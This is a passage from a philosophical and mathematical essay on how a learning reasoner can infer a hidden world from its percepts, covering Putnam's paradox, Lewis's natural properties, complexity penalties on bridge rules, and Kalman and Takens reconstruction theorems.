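Putnam extended the argument to computing machines. Psychologists in his day often described the brain as a computer that builds a picture of the world in an inner language. Putnam objected that the program for using this language deals only with what is inside the computer. The program may determine which symbols follow which, but it doesn't determine which outside things the symbols stand for.

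Putnam rejected the realist's assumption that a language could have a complete set of rules for its use and still need an interpretation; he did not conclude that "cat" might mean cherries. On his view, people understand a sentence by knowing how to verify it, so they need no separate interpretation to connect its words to the world.

### Natural properties

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thought the conclusion so incredible that one of the premises had to be wrong. He blamed the premise that words refer to whatever would make our whole theory true. This works well enough for a few new words at a time. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because "murder" already has a meaning. But if we give every word its meaning this way at once, no word already has a meaning that could limit the choice, and almost any world will provide some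 interpretation that makes the theory true.

David Lewis therefore proposed a further constraint, which he credited to G. H. Merrill. Most of the classes we could form are gerrymandered, like the class that contains the nail and the pebble but not the beetle. A few are natural, meaning that their members really resemble one another, and these are more eligible to be what our words mean. Lewis treated naturalness as a matter of degree. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the more steps it takes to define them in terms of physics. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and metal things a more natural class than green things. "Grue" things, which are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise, form a less natural class still. For Lewis, the correct interpretation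 is the one that best balances making our theory true against giving our words natural meanings.

In the lamp example, there are 8 possible choices for X, since each of the three hidden things either has the property or doesn't, and 6 ways to pair the lamps with the things. That gives 48 interpretations, of which 6 make the engineer's theory true. If we fix the pairing, we still can't refute the theory, because exactly one choice of X makes it true for each pairing. But suppose X must be a natural property and the only candidates are being metal, being an animal and being a stone. Each applies to only one of the hidden things, but two lamps are shining, so none of the remaining 18 interpretations makes the theory true.

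If there had been two nails and a beetle behind the panel, "metal" would have worked, with the beetle paired with the dark lamp. The hidden things would still not be batteries, but whether the theory is true now depends on what they are like as well as how many there are.

### "Just more theory"

Putnam had already answered proposals of this kind. Some philosophers held that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam replied that adding this claim to our beliefs just adds more theory, and we can reinterpret the word "cause" along with the rest. The same would apply to "natural". Under a suitable interpretation, the sentence "our words refer to natural classes" would be true even though our words referred to gerrymandered ones.

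Lewis answered that the constraint is that our words must actually refer to natural classes, not that a theory about natural classes must come out true. Our words could conform to this constraint whether or not anyone had stated it, just as a planet's orbit conforms to the law of gravity whether or not anyone has a theory of gravity. Lewis admitted that this answer would not win a debate, because an opponent can always ask what the words in the latest answer refer to, but he thought this showed only that a true account can lose an argument.

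Lewis concluded that what a word means depends partly on facts about the world, not only on how we interpret it. He also saw why the rejoinder is tempting. We seem to give our words their meanings ourselves, and as Putnam wrote, "We interpret our languages or nothing does". If that were so, any constraint would depend on something we had said or thought, and would therefore be more theory.

Lewis's reply shows that a constraint could work without being part of our theory, but it is less convincing as evidence that this particular constraint exists. He was confident that some constraint did, because he took Putnam's conclusion to be plainly false, but he said only that he was inclined to favour natural properties. Newman had considered whether importance might be a basic feature of relations in the world, and called the idea absurd. Lewis thought it was part of ordinary science, since physicists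 claim to discover which properties are fundamental. Newman and Lewis disagree about whether some classifications are objectively better than others, and no percept could settle that directly.

### A reasoner with a limited choice of bridge rules

Newman and Putnam started with a theory and asked what could make it true, whereas a learning reasoner has to choose a theory. But Newman could use any set of pairs as a relation, just as the counter could use any table as a bridge rule.

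A working reasoner does not have to consider every table. Suppose it considers only 1,000 bridge rules and its physics is a counter. Combined with the counter, each rule gives exactly one sequence of percepts, so the rules can fit at most 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 bits. If the percepts came from coin tosses, the chance that any rule fitted would be below one in a thousand. A fit would therefore be evidence for the joint hypothesis of physics and bridge rule. Ketland's theorem would also no longer apply, because "there is a bridge rule" would cover only those 1,000 rules.

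Newman argued that for such a restriction to work, the restricted class of relations must apply to unperceived events, and logic alone must not guarantee that some relation in the class has whatever structure we specify. He added that we would need evidence that some structures are missing from the class. With a finite list of bridge rules and a known physics, we can check whether any are missing by counting.

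He himself suggested that we know one relation directly, that of being next to something in space and time. A reasoner already has part of this, because its percepts arrive in order and it can assume that the states behind them come in the same order. But order in time is not enough, because the counter also advances exactly in step with the percepts.

A restriction also doesn't settle what the latent states stand for. Engineers can build it into the search procedure so that the machine never tries other bridge rules. The machine then conforms to the restriction without having any belief about it, as Lewis required, and nobody can weaken it by reinterpreting a sentence. But the restriction applies to programs inside the machine, so it doesn't answer Putnam's question about which outside things the machine's symbols refer to. If Lewis is right, the answer depends partly on which properties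 are natural, and the engineers can't put that fact into the program.

The remaining problem is how to justify the choice of class. Suppose Cai, the imaginary reasoner in the grid world, considers only colour codes that treat all four directions alike. Cai can then keep Hypothesis A, in which the upper left corner stays white, but not the amended Hypothesis B. If Cai also allows exceptions for particular directions, it can keep both.

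Cai can't learn from more percepts which class of bridge rules to use. Percepts could refute a class only if the physics were also restricted, because a flexible enough physics can be adjusted to fit the percepts under almost any rule that is able to produce them all. So Cai's belief about the corner depends on a restriction that it adopted for some reason other than its percepts. Bensinger's limit on the complexity of bridge rules is such a restriction, and it needs a justification too.

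## Does a penalty on complex bridge rules solve the problem?

We can limit bridge rules in the way that Solomonoff's procedure limits programs, by giving less weight to longer ones. Let L(T) be the description length of the physics, which is the number of bits it takes to write the physics in some fixed language, and let L(B) be the description length of the bridge rule. The plain proposal gives each joint hypothesis the starting weight 2^(−L(T)−L(B)), which Bayes' rule then multiplies by the likelihood. If we take logarithms and reverse the sign, we find that the reasoner should prefer the joint hypothesis with the smallest value of

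L(T) + L(B) − log₂ P(o_1 … o_n | T, B).

The last term is zero if the hypothesis predicted every percept with certainty, and it grows by one bit for each percept to which the hypothesis assigned probability 1/2.

### Tables and addresses

Under this proposal, a table's length now counts toward the penalty. If the percepts are binary, each row takes one bit, so a table for n percepts takes n bits. We can allow 20 more bits for the counter and the instruction to look up its current number. Suppose the percepts follow a law that predicts each one correctly and takes 600 bits to write, including its bridge rule.

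| Percepts so far | Counter with table | Law with its bridge rule | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 bits | 600 bits | 2^480 to 1 for the table |
| 580 | 600 bits | 600 bits | Even |
| 600 | 620 bits | 600 bits | About a million to 1 for the law |
| 700 | 720 bits | 600 bits | 2^120 to 1 for the law |

In the early rows, the reasoner assigns most of its probability to tables, but this does little harm. A table that continues with 0 is the same length as one that continues with 1, so the reasoner considers both percepts equally likely until it has evidence for the law.

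It takes more percepts for an imperfect law to give a shorter description than the table. If the law assigns 90% probability to each percept it predicts and is right nine times in ten, each percept still takes about 0.47 bits to encode on average. The law and these extra bits together become shorter than the table after about 1,090 percepts.

An address in a universe that contains everything usually takes about as many bits as a table of the percepts. There are 524,287 addresses of fewer than 19 bits and 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 binary percepts, so more than half of the strings need an address of at least 19 bits. The apricot fails for the same reason, since its bridge rule needs a new row for every experience.

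### A bridge rule that contains the predictor

The penalty works against tables because they grow with the number of percepts. It does much less against a counter whose bridge rule runs a forecasting program, because that program stays the same length however many percepts there are.

Suppose the law in the example consists of a 400-bit physics and a 200-bit bridge rule. We can move the whole physics into the bridge rule, which then simulates the world up to step t and works out what the reasoner would perceive. The physics then contains only a counter that supplies t. Alternatively, we can add a law of nature to the physics that computes each percept and writes it in one special place, from which the bridge rule copies it. If the extra instructions take 20 bits in each case, the lengths are as follows.

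| Joint hypothesis | Physics | Bridge rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Counter, with everything else in the bridge rule | 10 | 610 | 620 |
| Everything in the physics | 610 | 10 | 620 |

The 20 bits make the ordinary hypothesis about a million times as probable as either of the others. But those bits come only from the instructions that connect the parts. In a language with a built-in clock and a short command for running one program inside another, those instructions might take 2 bits, and the odds would be four to one. All three hypotheses make the same predictions, so no percept can increase the odds.

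The counter can even be more probable than the ordinary hypothesis. Its bridge rule only has to predict the percepts, and the shortest program that does so might not simulate a world. If such a program predicts the same percepts in 550 bits, the counter takes 570 bits in total and is about a billion times as probable.

The penalty doesn't always count against hidden things. A law that governs every tile of a grid already covers the tiles that Cai can't see, and an exception for those tiles would make the law longer. Whether the reasoner believes in hidden things depends on which program is shortest.

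Rathmanner and Hutter would not regard this as a defect. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), they argue that from a purely utilitarian point of view only predictions matter, not models, because we use predictions to make decisions and often revise or overturn our models anyway. This is reasonable for a reasoner that cares only about its future percepts, but one that wants to know what is in the corner of Cai's grid needs more than predictions.

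### Odds that never change

We can assign lengths to Cai's two surviving hypotheses to see how much the penalty determines on its own. Hypothesis A has awkward laws and a plain colour code, so we can suppose its physics takes 40 bits and its bridge rule 5. The amended Hypothesis B has one simple law and a colour code with exceptions, so we can suppose its physics takes 15 bits and its bridge rule 20. The totals are 45 bits for A and 35 for B, so B starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 over A.

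The two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, so these odds will stay the same however many percepts Cai receives. If these are the only candidates, Cai will always be 99.9% sure that the upper left corner turns grey every other step. People are about this sure of many things they have checked, but Cai's confidence comes entirely from a ten-bit difference in how the hypotheses are written down.

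Cai could defend its confidence by saying that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and might point to the success of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which gives more weight to short programs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that simplicity explains this success. The predictor is in effect a weighted average of many forecasters. If one of them has starting weight v, the average gives any run of percepts at least v times the probability that forecaster gives it. If we measure the loss on each percept as −log₂ of the probability given to it, the average's total loss exceeds the forecaster's by at most −log₂ v, no matter how long the run is. So if a good forecaster has a starting weight of only 1/1,024, the reasoner's total loss over its whole life is at most 10 bits more than that forecaster's.

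This guarantee holds for any positive weights, whether they favour short programs or long ones. As Sterkenburg argues, the predictor does well because it gives some weight to every candidate, and it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds. Poor starting weights matter little where percepts can correct them. But percepts can't correct Cai's weights about the corner, so the guarantee gives Cai no reason to trust them.

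### A heavier penalty on the bridge rule

Nothing obliges us to count a bit of bridge rule the same as a bit of physics. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses*, Bensinger worried that designers might not give the right complexity penalty to one kind of hypothesis relative to the other, and thought it risky to draw a permanent artificial line between them. We can see what is at stake by giving the bridge rule a weight w, so that the reasoner minimises

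L(T) + w × L(B).

This is 40 + 5w for Hypothesis A and 15 + 20w for the amended Hypothesis B. The two are equal at w = 25/15, or about 1.67, so Cai's preference flips there.

| Weight w | Hypothesis A | Amended Hypothesis B | Cai's confidence that the corner stays white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 35 | 0.1% |
| 1.67 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 55 | 97% |
| 3 | 55 | 75 | 99.9999% |

If a designer changed w from 1 to 2, Cai's opinion about the corner would reverse, and Cai would never receive a percept that showed which setting was better.

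We can at least rule out extreme values of w. If w is zero, the table recipe works again, and if w is enormous, the reasoner ends up believing in a world made only of its own percepts. That still leaves a wide range of values in between.

The reasoner might try to learn w from cases that could be decided from percepts. It could examine a thousand instruments that it can check from outside, and find out how often an odd reading came from an odd instrument and how often from an odd world. This would be useful evidence about a new instrument of the same kind. But to apply it to the corner, Cai would have to assume that the cases it can never check resemble the ones it can, and percepts don't support that assumption either.

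### Where does the bridge begin?

Penalizing a bridge rule's complexity also requires deciding what belongs to the rule. One reader of Bensinger's proposal asked what distinguishes a retina from a pair of reading glasses. If a robot holds a magnifying glass at the right distance from its camera, the room looks upside down. The robot can find out by experiment that the glass inverts the image and that gravity has not reversed, and so learn something about an object in the world. But the camera's own lens, the chip behind it and the software that processes the chip's output also change the image.

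Suppose it takes 8 bits to describe what the magnifying glass does, 10 for the lens, 12 for the chip, 5 for decoding the chip's signal, and 100 for the rest of the world. The robot can put the boundary between physics and bridge rule in four places.

| The bridge rule begins at | L(T) | L(B) | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The magnifying glass | 100 | 35 | 135 | 170 |
| The lens | 108 | 27 | 135 | 162 |
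| The chip | 118 | 17 | 135 | 152 |
| The decoding | 130 | 5 | 135 | 140 |

With equal weights, the robot has no preference among the four hypotheses. With w = 2, it is about a billion times as confident in the last as in the first, although they all describe the same chain of events. The choice affects what the robot thinks exists. If its bridge rule begins at the magnifying glass, its world model contains no lens that it could clean.

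Putting the lens in the physics can save bits even with equal weights. A lens obeys the same law of refraction as a window or a glass of water, so a physics that already contains the law can describe the lens in a few more bits. If the bridge rule includes the lens but can't refer to the physics, it needs its own copy of the law. This favours moving the line between the physics and the bridge rule inwards for as long as the ordinary laws help to explain what happens. The bridge rule would then only have to specify where the robot's transistors are and which voltage counts as a 1.

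The bridge rule from physics to observations may take many bits to specify. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained that physicists write their theories in terms of things like quantum fields, and nobody has a short formula that leads from quantum fields to the pixels of a particular camera. Kosoy called the translation "monstrous". A joint hypothesis can therefore be complex even when the physics it contains is simple.

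She also described a case in which the penalty gives a bad result. Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel turns black. The AI considers the hypothesis that one of the constants of nature changes whenever all its pixels are black, and that ordinary physics holds otherwise. A physicist would dismiss this, since a towel on a camera has no special place in the laws of nature. But "all pixels are black" is a short condition in terms of percepts, so the exception adds very little to the length of the hypothesis. If it adds 15 bits, the strange hypothesis starts with 1/32,768 of the weight of the ordinary one. If the strange hypothesis also implies that the world carries on normally once the towel comes off, the AI can never refute it.

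This problem is worse if the physics may refer to the bridge rule. In a single undivided program, the law about black pixels can reuse the bridge rule's description of the camera, which is why the law is so short. If the physics has to stand alone, the law must specify the camera in terms of fields and particles, which might take hundreds of bits more. So it helps to let the bridge rule refer to the physics but not the reverse. The total is then L(T) + L(B | T), where L(T) is the length of the physics and L(B | T) is the length of the bridge rule given the physics. With this penalty, the lens takes few bits to describe and the towel law takes many. The penalty doesn't solve the problem of the counter, since the bridge rule can still contain a whole predictor.

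The forum post *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* divides the bridge into two parts: a function that gives the experiences present at any place in the physical world, and a pointer to the reasoner's own place. The pointer also has a length, about 30 bits if it has to pick out one of a billion similar machines.

The post uses this division to discuss an argument about consciousness from a talk by the writer cube_flipper. If experiences depend on something fairly simple and physical, such as the brain's electromagnetic field, the function can read them off directly. If they depend on what the brain computes, the function must first specify which physical events count as which computation. For a computer, this could involve logic gates, machine code, a programming language and the program, and each layer adds bits. According to the argument, we should therefore believe the theory about fields.

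The author found this hard to accept and suspected that there is a short definition of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation, though nobody has found it. The author was also unsure that Solomonoff induction would keep the parts separate, since it "might squish things together for reasons of compression". One commenter rejected the whole approach, arguing that the bridge is part of our description of the world, not the world itself, so its length is no evidence about what exists. If that is right, the objection also applies to Cai's colour codes. A defender of the approach would have to reply that the true bridge rule describes a real process, such as light striking a sensor, and that real processes tend to have short descriptions.

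### Which language?

All these lengths depend on the language in which we write the hypotheses. The standard answer is the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages, meaning languages in which one can write any program, the lengths of a hypothesis differ by at most a constant that is the same for every hypothesis. For example, if a 50-bit program can translate anything written in language V into language U, then whatever takes k bits in V takes at most k + 50 bits in U. A translator in the other direction bounds the lengths in V in the same way.

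A constant of 50 bits hardly matters when comparing descriptions millions of bits long, but Cai's hypotheses differ by only ten bits. In a language with short words for A's laws, A's physics might take 10 bits instead of 40. If the other lengths stayed the same, the totals would be 15 and 35, and Cai would be almost certain that the corner stays white. Sterkenburg points out that if we choose the two languages first and then look at longer and longer sequences, the difference in description length per percept shrinks toward zero. But if we start with a particular sequence and then choose the languages, the difference can be as large as we like.

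We could try to write hypotheses in a language whose basic words stand for what Lewis called natural properties. The reasoner would then need to know which properties are natural, and its only evidence is its percepts.

The choice of language matters less in theory if the reasoner only needs predictions, because Solomonoff's convergence result holds for every universal language. But a real reasoner has to replace his procedure with something computable, which loses this guarantee. Putnam showed in 1963 that for every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it never does better than a coin toss. A program can generate this sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing as the next percept a bit with a probability of at most one half.

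For example, a simple predictor might count the ones so far and give the next 1 a probability of

(number of ones + 1) / (number of percepts + 2).

The predictor starts by assigning probability 1/2 to a 1, and we break the tie by choosing 0. It then assigns probability 1/3 to a 1, so we choose 1. The probability returns to 1/2, and we choose 0 again. The sequence alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and the predictor never learns the pattern. A predictor that used the previous bit could learn this sequence easily, but it would be unable to learn some other sequence.

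Sterkenburg reports that in 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth posed a dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff's procedure. When critics object that the procedure depends on the choice of language, defenders reply that all versions converge in the end. When critics object that nobody can run it, defenders reply that we can approximate it. But two computable approximations can have different blind spots and need not converge with each other, so the second reply undermines the first.

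Sterkenburg argues that "approximate Solomonoff's predictor" gives almost no guidance, because for any computable prediction method, we can devise a universal language and a limit on running time under which that method counts as an approximation. He thinks it is more useful to admit that every real learning method has a bias and ask which bias suits the problem. If a reasoner learns its physics and its bridge rule together, the designers' choice of language can therefore affect its predictions as well as its beliefs about unobserved parts of the world.

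### Random automata as bridge rules

If true bridge rules are as long as Kosoy expects, a length penalty can strongly favor false hypotheses. She told Filan that a false hypothesis with a simpler bridge rule might save a hundred bits, which would make its prior probability 2^100 times as high as it would be without the saving. In a discussion under the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, participants were concerned that someone could exploit the penalty by devising a false hypothesis with a shorter bridge rule than the true one. One commenter suggested a prior that would remove this advantage.

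The suggestion is to penalise the physics for its length and the bridge rule for something closer to the effort of running it. The laws of physics are probably short, but it may take an enormous amount of computation to follow them. With a bridge rule it may be the other way round, since a camera does its work quickly even if it takes many pages to describe. The proposal draws a sequence of percepts in four steps:

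1. Draw a hypothesis h from Solomonoff's prior. This is the physics, and it prints a stream of bits.
2. Draw a number m from a simple distribution with a very long tail, such as one in which the probability of m is proportional to m^(−1−α) for some small α.
3. Draw a finite automaton with m states by filling in its table of transitions at random. For each state and each input bit, the table gives the next state, and every state is equally likely to fill each entry.
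4. Feed the output of h into the automaton. What comes out is the sequence of percepts.

The long tail in step 2 allows very large bridge rules. With α = 0.1, about one draw in four gives an automaton with more than a million states.

Another commenter had considered a similar idea and run into trouble with giant universes. Imagine a physics that runs every possible program by repeatedly giving each a little time in turn. A short program can do this, so Solomonoff's prior gives this universe a large weight. Its output contains every computable sequence of percepts. The bridge rule only has to pick out the right one, and if complexity in the bridge rule is barely penalized, the reasoner needs no other physics. This is the same as the counter problem, except that the counter's universe contains nothing.

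The proposer replied that this prior does penalize complexity in the bridge rule. To pick out the output of an n-bit program, the reasoner needs an automaton whose number of states grows at least in proportion to n. Suppose, for example, that the giant universe prints a program's name before each bit the program produces. The automaton has to compare each name with the target program's name, and it needs a state for each bit it has matched so far.

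Suppose, then, that the reasoner needs a particular automaton with n states, and that step 3 produces a random one with m states. We can estimate the chance that the random automaton contains the needed one as follows. There are m × (m − 1) × … × (m − n + 1) ways to choose which of the m states will serve as the n needed ones, in order. This is m!/(m − n)!, which is roughly m^n when m is much larger than n². Each needed state has two entries in the table, one for an input of 0 and one for an input of 1. All 2n entries have to lead to the right states, and each does so with probability 1/m. The expected number of copies is therefore

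m!/(m − n)! × m^(−2n) ≈ m^n × m^(−2n) = m^(−n),

and the chance of finding at least one copy can't be higher than this.

With n = 20 and m = 1,000, there are about 8.3 × 10^59 ways to choose the states, and each works with probability 10^(−120). This gives about 8 × 10^(−61), close to the estimate of 10^(−60). If the 20-bit program were itself the physics, its weight would be 2^(−20), or about one in a million. The route through the giant universe is less likely by a factor of about 10^54. No other value of m closes this gap, because for n = 20 the exact expression is largest when m is about 25, where it is still below 2 × 10^(−33).

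The weak point in this reply is the number of states. If a more convenient arrangement of the giant universe let a two-state automaton replace the 20-state one, the chance at m = 1,000 would be about one in a million, and the giant universe would be no worse than the direct route. The proposer stated that the number of states must grow in proportion to n but did not prove this for every arrangement.

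A weaker conclusion holds in any case. Once we fix the giant universe, each automaton produces only one sequence of percepts. If the 2^20 programs of 20 bits all print different sequences, the probabilities of these sequences add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 2^(−20). The giant universe therefore can't improve the probabilities for 20-bit programs in general, although it might for a few.

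The estimate is also a problem for the proposal itself, because it applies to true bridge rules as well as to tricks. If the link between the world and a camera requires a particular automaton with 20 states, the chance of drawing it at m = 1,000 is again about 10^(−60). A bridge rule that just copies its input needs only one state, and the expected number of such states is 1/m, or one in a thousand. A false hypothesis with the simpler bridge rule would still have an enormous advantage, which the new prior was meant to remove. The prior might succeed if a vast number of different automata served equally well as the true bridge rule, because their probabilities would add up, but we can't infer how many there are from the estimate for one particular automaton.

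The two commenters disagreed about how precise such a prior needs to be. The one who raised the giant universes feared that any remaining gap between the written prior and the right one could cause trouble. The one who proposed the prior expected an approximate match to be enough, and thought it should be possible to prove that two reasoners with this prior, in the same universe and with roughly the same information, would reach similar beliefs as α approaches zero. Such a theorem would be valuable, but it would not show that those beliefs are accurate. Two copies of Cai with the same prior would agree completely about the upper left corner even if they were both wrong.

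## What can be recovered without knowing the bridge rule?

Cai's two hypotheses disagree about a corner of the grid, but under both, the grid ends up alternating between two states, so Cai can believe that without choosing a hypothesis. A feature that all observationally equivalent joint hypotheses share is called an invariant. The invariants depend on which bridge rules the reasoner considers, and mathematicians have worked them out for some broad classes of rules.

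### Two tanks and a gauge

The simplest such class is linear. The state x is a list of numbers, a fixed matrix A takes each state to the next, and a fixed row of weights C turns the state into a reading y:

x_(t+1) = A x_t, y_t = C x_t.

A is the physics, together with the starting state, and C is the bridge rule.

Suppose the world consists of two leaking tanks. One keeps 90% of its water each minute and the other keeps 50%. Each starts with one litre, and a gauge shows their total. Another world has two quantities, p and q. Each minute, p takes q's previous value and q changes to 1.4q − 0.45p. Its gauge shows only p.

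| | Two tanks | Coupled world |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of A | (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) and (−0.45, 1.4) |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Starting state | (1, 1) | (2, 1.4) |
| After one minute | (0.9, 0.5) | (1.4, 1.06) |
| After two minutes | (0.81, 0.25) | (1.06, 0.854) |
| After three minutes | (0.729, 0.125) | (0.854, 0.7186) |
| Readings | 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854 | 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854 |

The two hypotheses predict the same readings forever. If the tanks hold a and b litres, we can set p = a + b and q = 0.9a + 0.5b, so that p is the total now and q is the total a minute later. The matrix S then has rows (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5), and the coupled world has physics SAS⁻¹ and bridge rule CS⁻¹. The same cancellation made the swap of black and white cells undetectable, but that swap only exchanged two labels. Here the hypotheses differ on whether the world has separate parts. In the two-tank world,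 water added to one tank never affects the other, whereas in the coupled world any change in q changes p a minute later.

A reasoner that knows neither A nor C can still learn something. If the state were a single number, each reading would be the same fraction of the one before. But 1.4 is 70% of 2, and 1.06 is about 76% of 1.4, so there must be at least two quantities. With exactly two, each reading is a fixed combination of the previous two, y_(t+2) = u y_(t+1) + v y_t, and the four readings give two equations:

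1.06 = 1.4u + 2v
0.854 = 1.06u + 1.4v.

The solution is u = 1.4 and v = −0.45. The decay rates are the solutions of λ² = 1.4λ − 0.45, which are 0.9 and 0.5. These are the eigenvalues of A, and both matrices in the table have them. A fifth reading of 0.7186 would support the assumption that two quantities are enough.

The readings do not determine how much water there is. If the 90% tank started with two litres and the gauge gave it half the weight, every reading would be the same.

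### Minimal models

Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) treats the general case. He imagined an experimenter who starts with a linear system at rest, applies a short, sharp pulse to each input in turn and records the outputs. Many systems might produce the same record, and he asked "how much of the physical world can be determined" from it. He proved that if the laws do not change with time, any two systems that produce the record with the fewest possible state variables differ only by a fixed, invertible change of coordinates. These minimal models therefore all have the same number of variables and the same decay rates.

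Kalman worked in continuous time, but Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, note that the results are the same for step-by-step systems, apart from details of interpretation. The tanks fit his set-up if we treat each tank's starting litre as the pulse.

The theorem covers only the part of a system that the inputs can influence and that influences the outputs. Kalman called these properties controllability and observability. If the 50% tank starts empty, or the gauge is not connected to it, the rate 0.5 never appears in the readings. Observability can fail even when the gauge is connected to every tank. We can test observability by writing C above CA, which for the tanks gives the rows (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5). The determinant is −0.4, which is not zero, so someone who knew A and C could work out both amounts from two readings. If both tanks kept 90%, the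 rows would be (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9), the determinant would be zero, and two litres in one tank would give the same readings as one litre in each.

One of Kalman's examples is an electrical circuit with an inductor and a capacitor of matched sizes. The applied voltage changes the sum of the inductor's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge, but this sum doesn't affect the current. The current depends on the voltage and on the difference between the flux and the charge, which the voltage can't change. If the circuit starts at rest, the difference stays at zero and the current always equals the voltage, so an experimenter at the terminals would mistake the circuit for a one-ohm resistor with no internal state. In another example, with four variables, one hidden variable would grow more than sevenfold per unit of time if left alone, while the response the experimenter records dies away.

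Kalman pointed out that Edward Moore had proved the same kind of theorem for finite automata. If a machine can get from any of its states to any other, then among all the machines that no single experiment can distinguish from it, only one has the fewest states, apart from relabelling. Cai's grid is an example from the fourth step on. Both hypotheses then amount to the same two-state machine, and the colour of the upper left corner is part of the label on a state.

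In 1963 Kalman wrote that nothing was known about nonlinear systems in this context. *Existence and uniqueness of minimal realizations of nonlinear systems* later extended the result to a large class of them, in which the laws and outputs are analytic functions, which are especially smooth.

The decay rate is an invariant only if the laws, including the bridge rule, stay the same over time. Suppose a gauge on a single tank reads 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The tank may be leaking, or it may be watertight while the gauge loses a tenth of its sensitivity each minute. Kalman found that for systems that change with time, the same record can fit one system that settles down and another that is unstable.

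### Takens's theorem

Few things in the world are linear. In 1981 the Dutch mathematician Floris Takens proved a theorem for deterministic systems of almost any shape. As Robinson (2005) states it, the possible states form a compact manifold M of dimension d, which is a smooth space of finite extent, such as a loop (d = 1) or the surface of a ball (d = 2). A smooth, reversible law φ takes each state to the next, and a smooth function h gives one number for each state. Now replace each state x by a block of 2d + 1 successive readings:

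x → (h(x), h(φ(x)), …, h(φ^(2d)(x))).

For almost any choice of φ and h, different states give different blocks, and the blocks form a smooth copy of M. *An Information Criterion for Inferring Coupling in Distributed Dynamical Systems* (2016) states that an observer can therefore reconstruct the physics, φ, from the readings, up to a smooth change of coordinates.

Suppose a wheel turns 30° a minute and has one lamp on its rim. Each minute, a reasoner receives only the lamp's height above the axle, measured in radii. A reading of 0.5 is ambiguous because the lamp passes that height on the way up and on the way down. The next reading shows which, since it will be 0.87 if the lamp is rising and 0 if it is falling. If we plot each height against the next one for every position of the wheel, we get an ellipse. The reasoner can learn from this that the states form a closed loop and that a full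 turn takes twelve steps, but not that the loop is a perfect circle.

Two readings were enough here, but the theorem uses three. With a less convenient reading, the plotted curve might cross itself, and the two positions of the wheel at the crossing would share the same pair of readings. A small change in the reading usually just moves a crossing in a flat plot, but in three dimensions even a tiny change usually separates the two strands. The same holds for larger d, because two d-dimensional pieces generally don't intersect in 2d + 1 dimensions.

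According to *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (2024), "almost any" means that the functions h that work form an open and dense set. Every function close enough to a working h also works, and there are working functions arbitrarily close to any h that fails. An open and dense set can still take up only a small share of the whole, so this doesn't imply that a randomly chosen h is likely to work.

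Takens let the physics and the bridge rule vary together. A decade later, as *Takens' embedding theorem with a continuous observable* (2015) recounts, Tim Sauer, James Yorke and Martin Casdagli proved a version in which the physics is fixed and only the bridge rule varies. This version suits a reasoner that lives in one world and doesn't know its own sensors. Engineers often have the opposite problem, in which the instrument is given and the dynamics may vary. *Delay Embedding of Periodic Orbits Using a Fixed Observation Function* (2017) gives the example of a probe that measures one component of a fluid's velocity at one point.

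A smooth change of coordinates preserves:

- the number of dimensions, and whether the space of states has loops or holes,
- which states repeat, and after how many steps,
- the Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearly identical states move apart,
- the entropies, which measure how much new information the system produces as it runs, and the fractal dimensions of the set on which it settles.

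*How much information about a dynamical system do its recurrences contain?* (2007) lists Lyapunov exponents, entropies and fractal dimensions as quantities that a change of coordinates leaves unchanged. The Lyapunov exponents show why this is plausible. If two states move apart by a factor e^(λt) over a time t, the exponent is λ. Suppose the change of coordinates stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 10. The measured growth over time t can then be wrong by at most a factor of 100, so the error in λ is at most (ln 100)/t, which goes to zero as t increases.

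The copy does not preserve distances, so it may put close states far apart and distant states close together, as *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) points out. It also does not show which coordinates are the natural ones. The coupled world is a small example of Takens's construction. Its state consists of one reading and the next, and it copies the tanks' dynamics faithfully without containing any tanks.

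This construction uses only percepts. A single reading may not be enough to predict the next one, but *Numerical Model Construction with Closed Observables* (2015) explains that for long enough blocks of consecutive readings, there is a function that maps each block to the next. A reasoner that aimed only to predict its readings could therefore end up with an accurate copy of the hidden dynamics without trying to describe a world.

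### Where the reconstruction fails

Takens's original theorem assumes that neither the readings nor the dynamics contain noise, so its guarantee doesn't cover noisy experimental data. If the copy puts two distant states close together, even a little noise in the readings can make them impossible to distinguish. Mathematicians have proved versions for systems with random influences, and *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) attributes the popularity of blocks of delayed readings partly to their relative robustness to noise.

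The theorem also makes no promise about any particular instrument. The Lorenz system is a simplified model of a layer of fluid heated from below:

dX/dt = −σX + σY
dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ
dZ/dt = XY − bZ.

Venturi, in *Lorenz equations*, points out that these equations stay the same if we reverse the signs of X and Y. The equation for Z is unaffected because it depends on X and Y only through their product. If we start one fluid at (X, Y, Z) and another at (−X, −Y, Z), they circulate in opposite directions but have the same Z at every moment. With the usual values r = 28 and b = 8/3, for example, the fluid can circulate steadily either way, with X and Y both about 8.5 or both about −8.5, and Z is 27 in both cases. A reasoner that reads only Z will never learn which way the fluid is turning, and it will reconstruct a system with one lobe instead of two.

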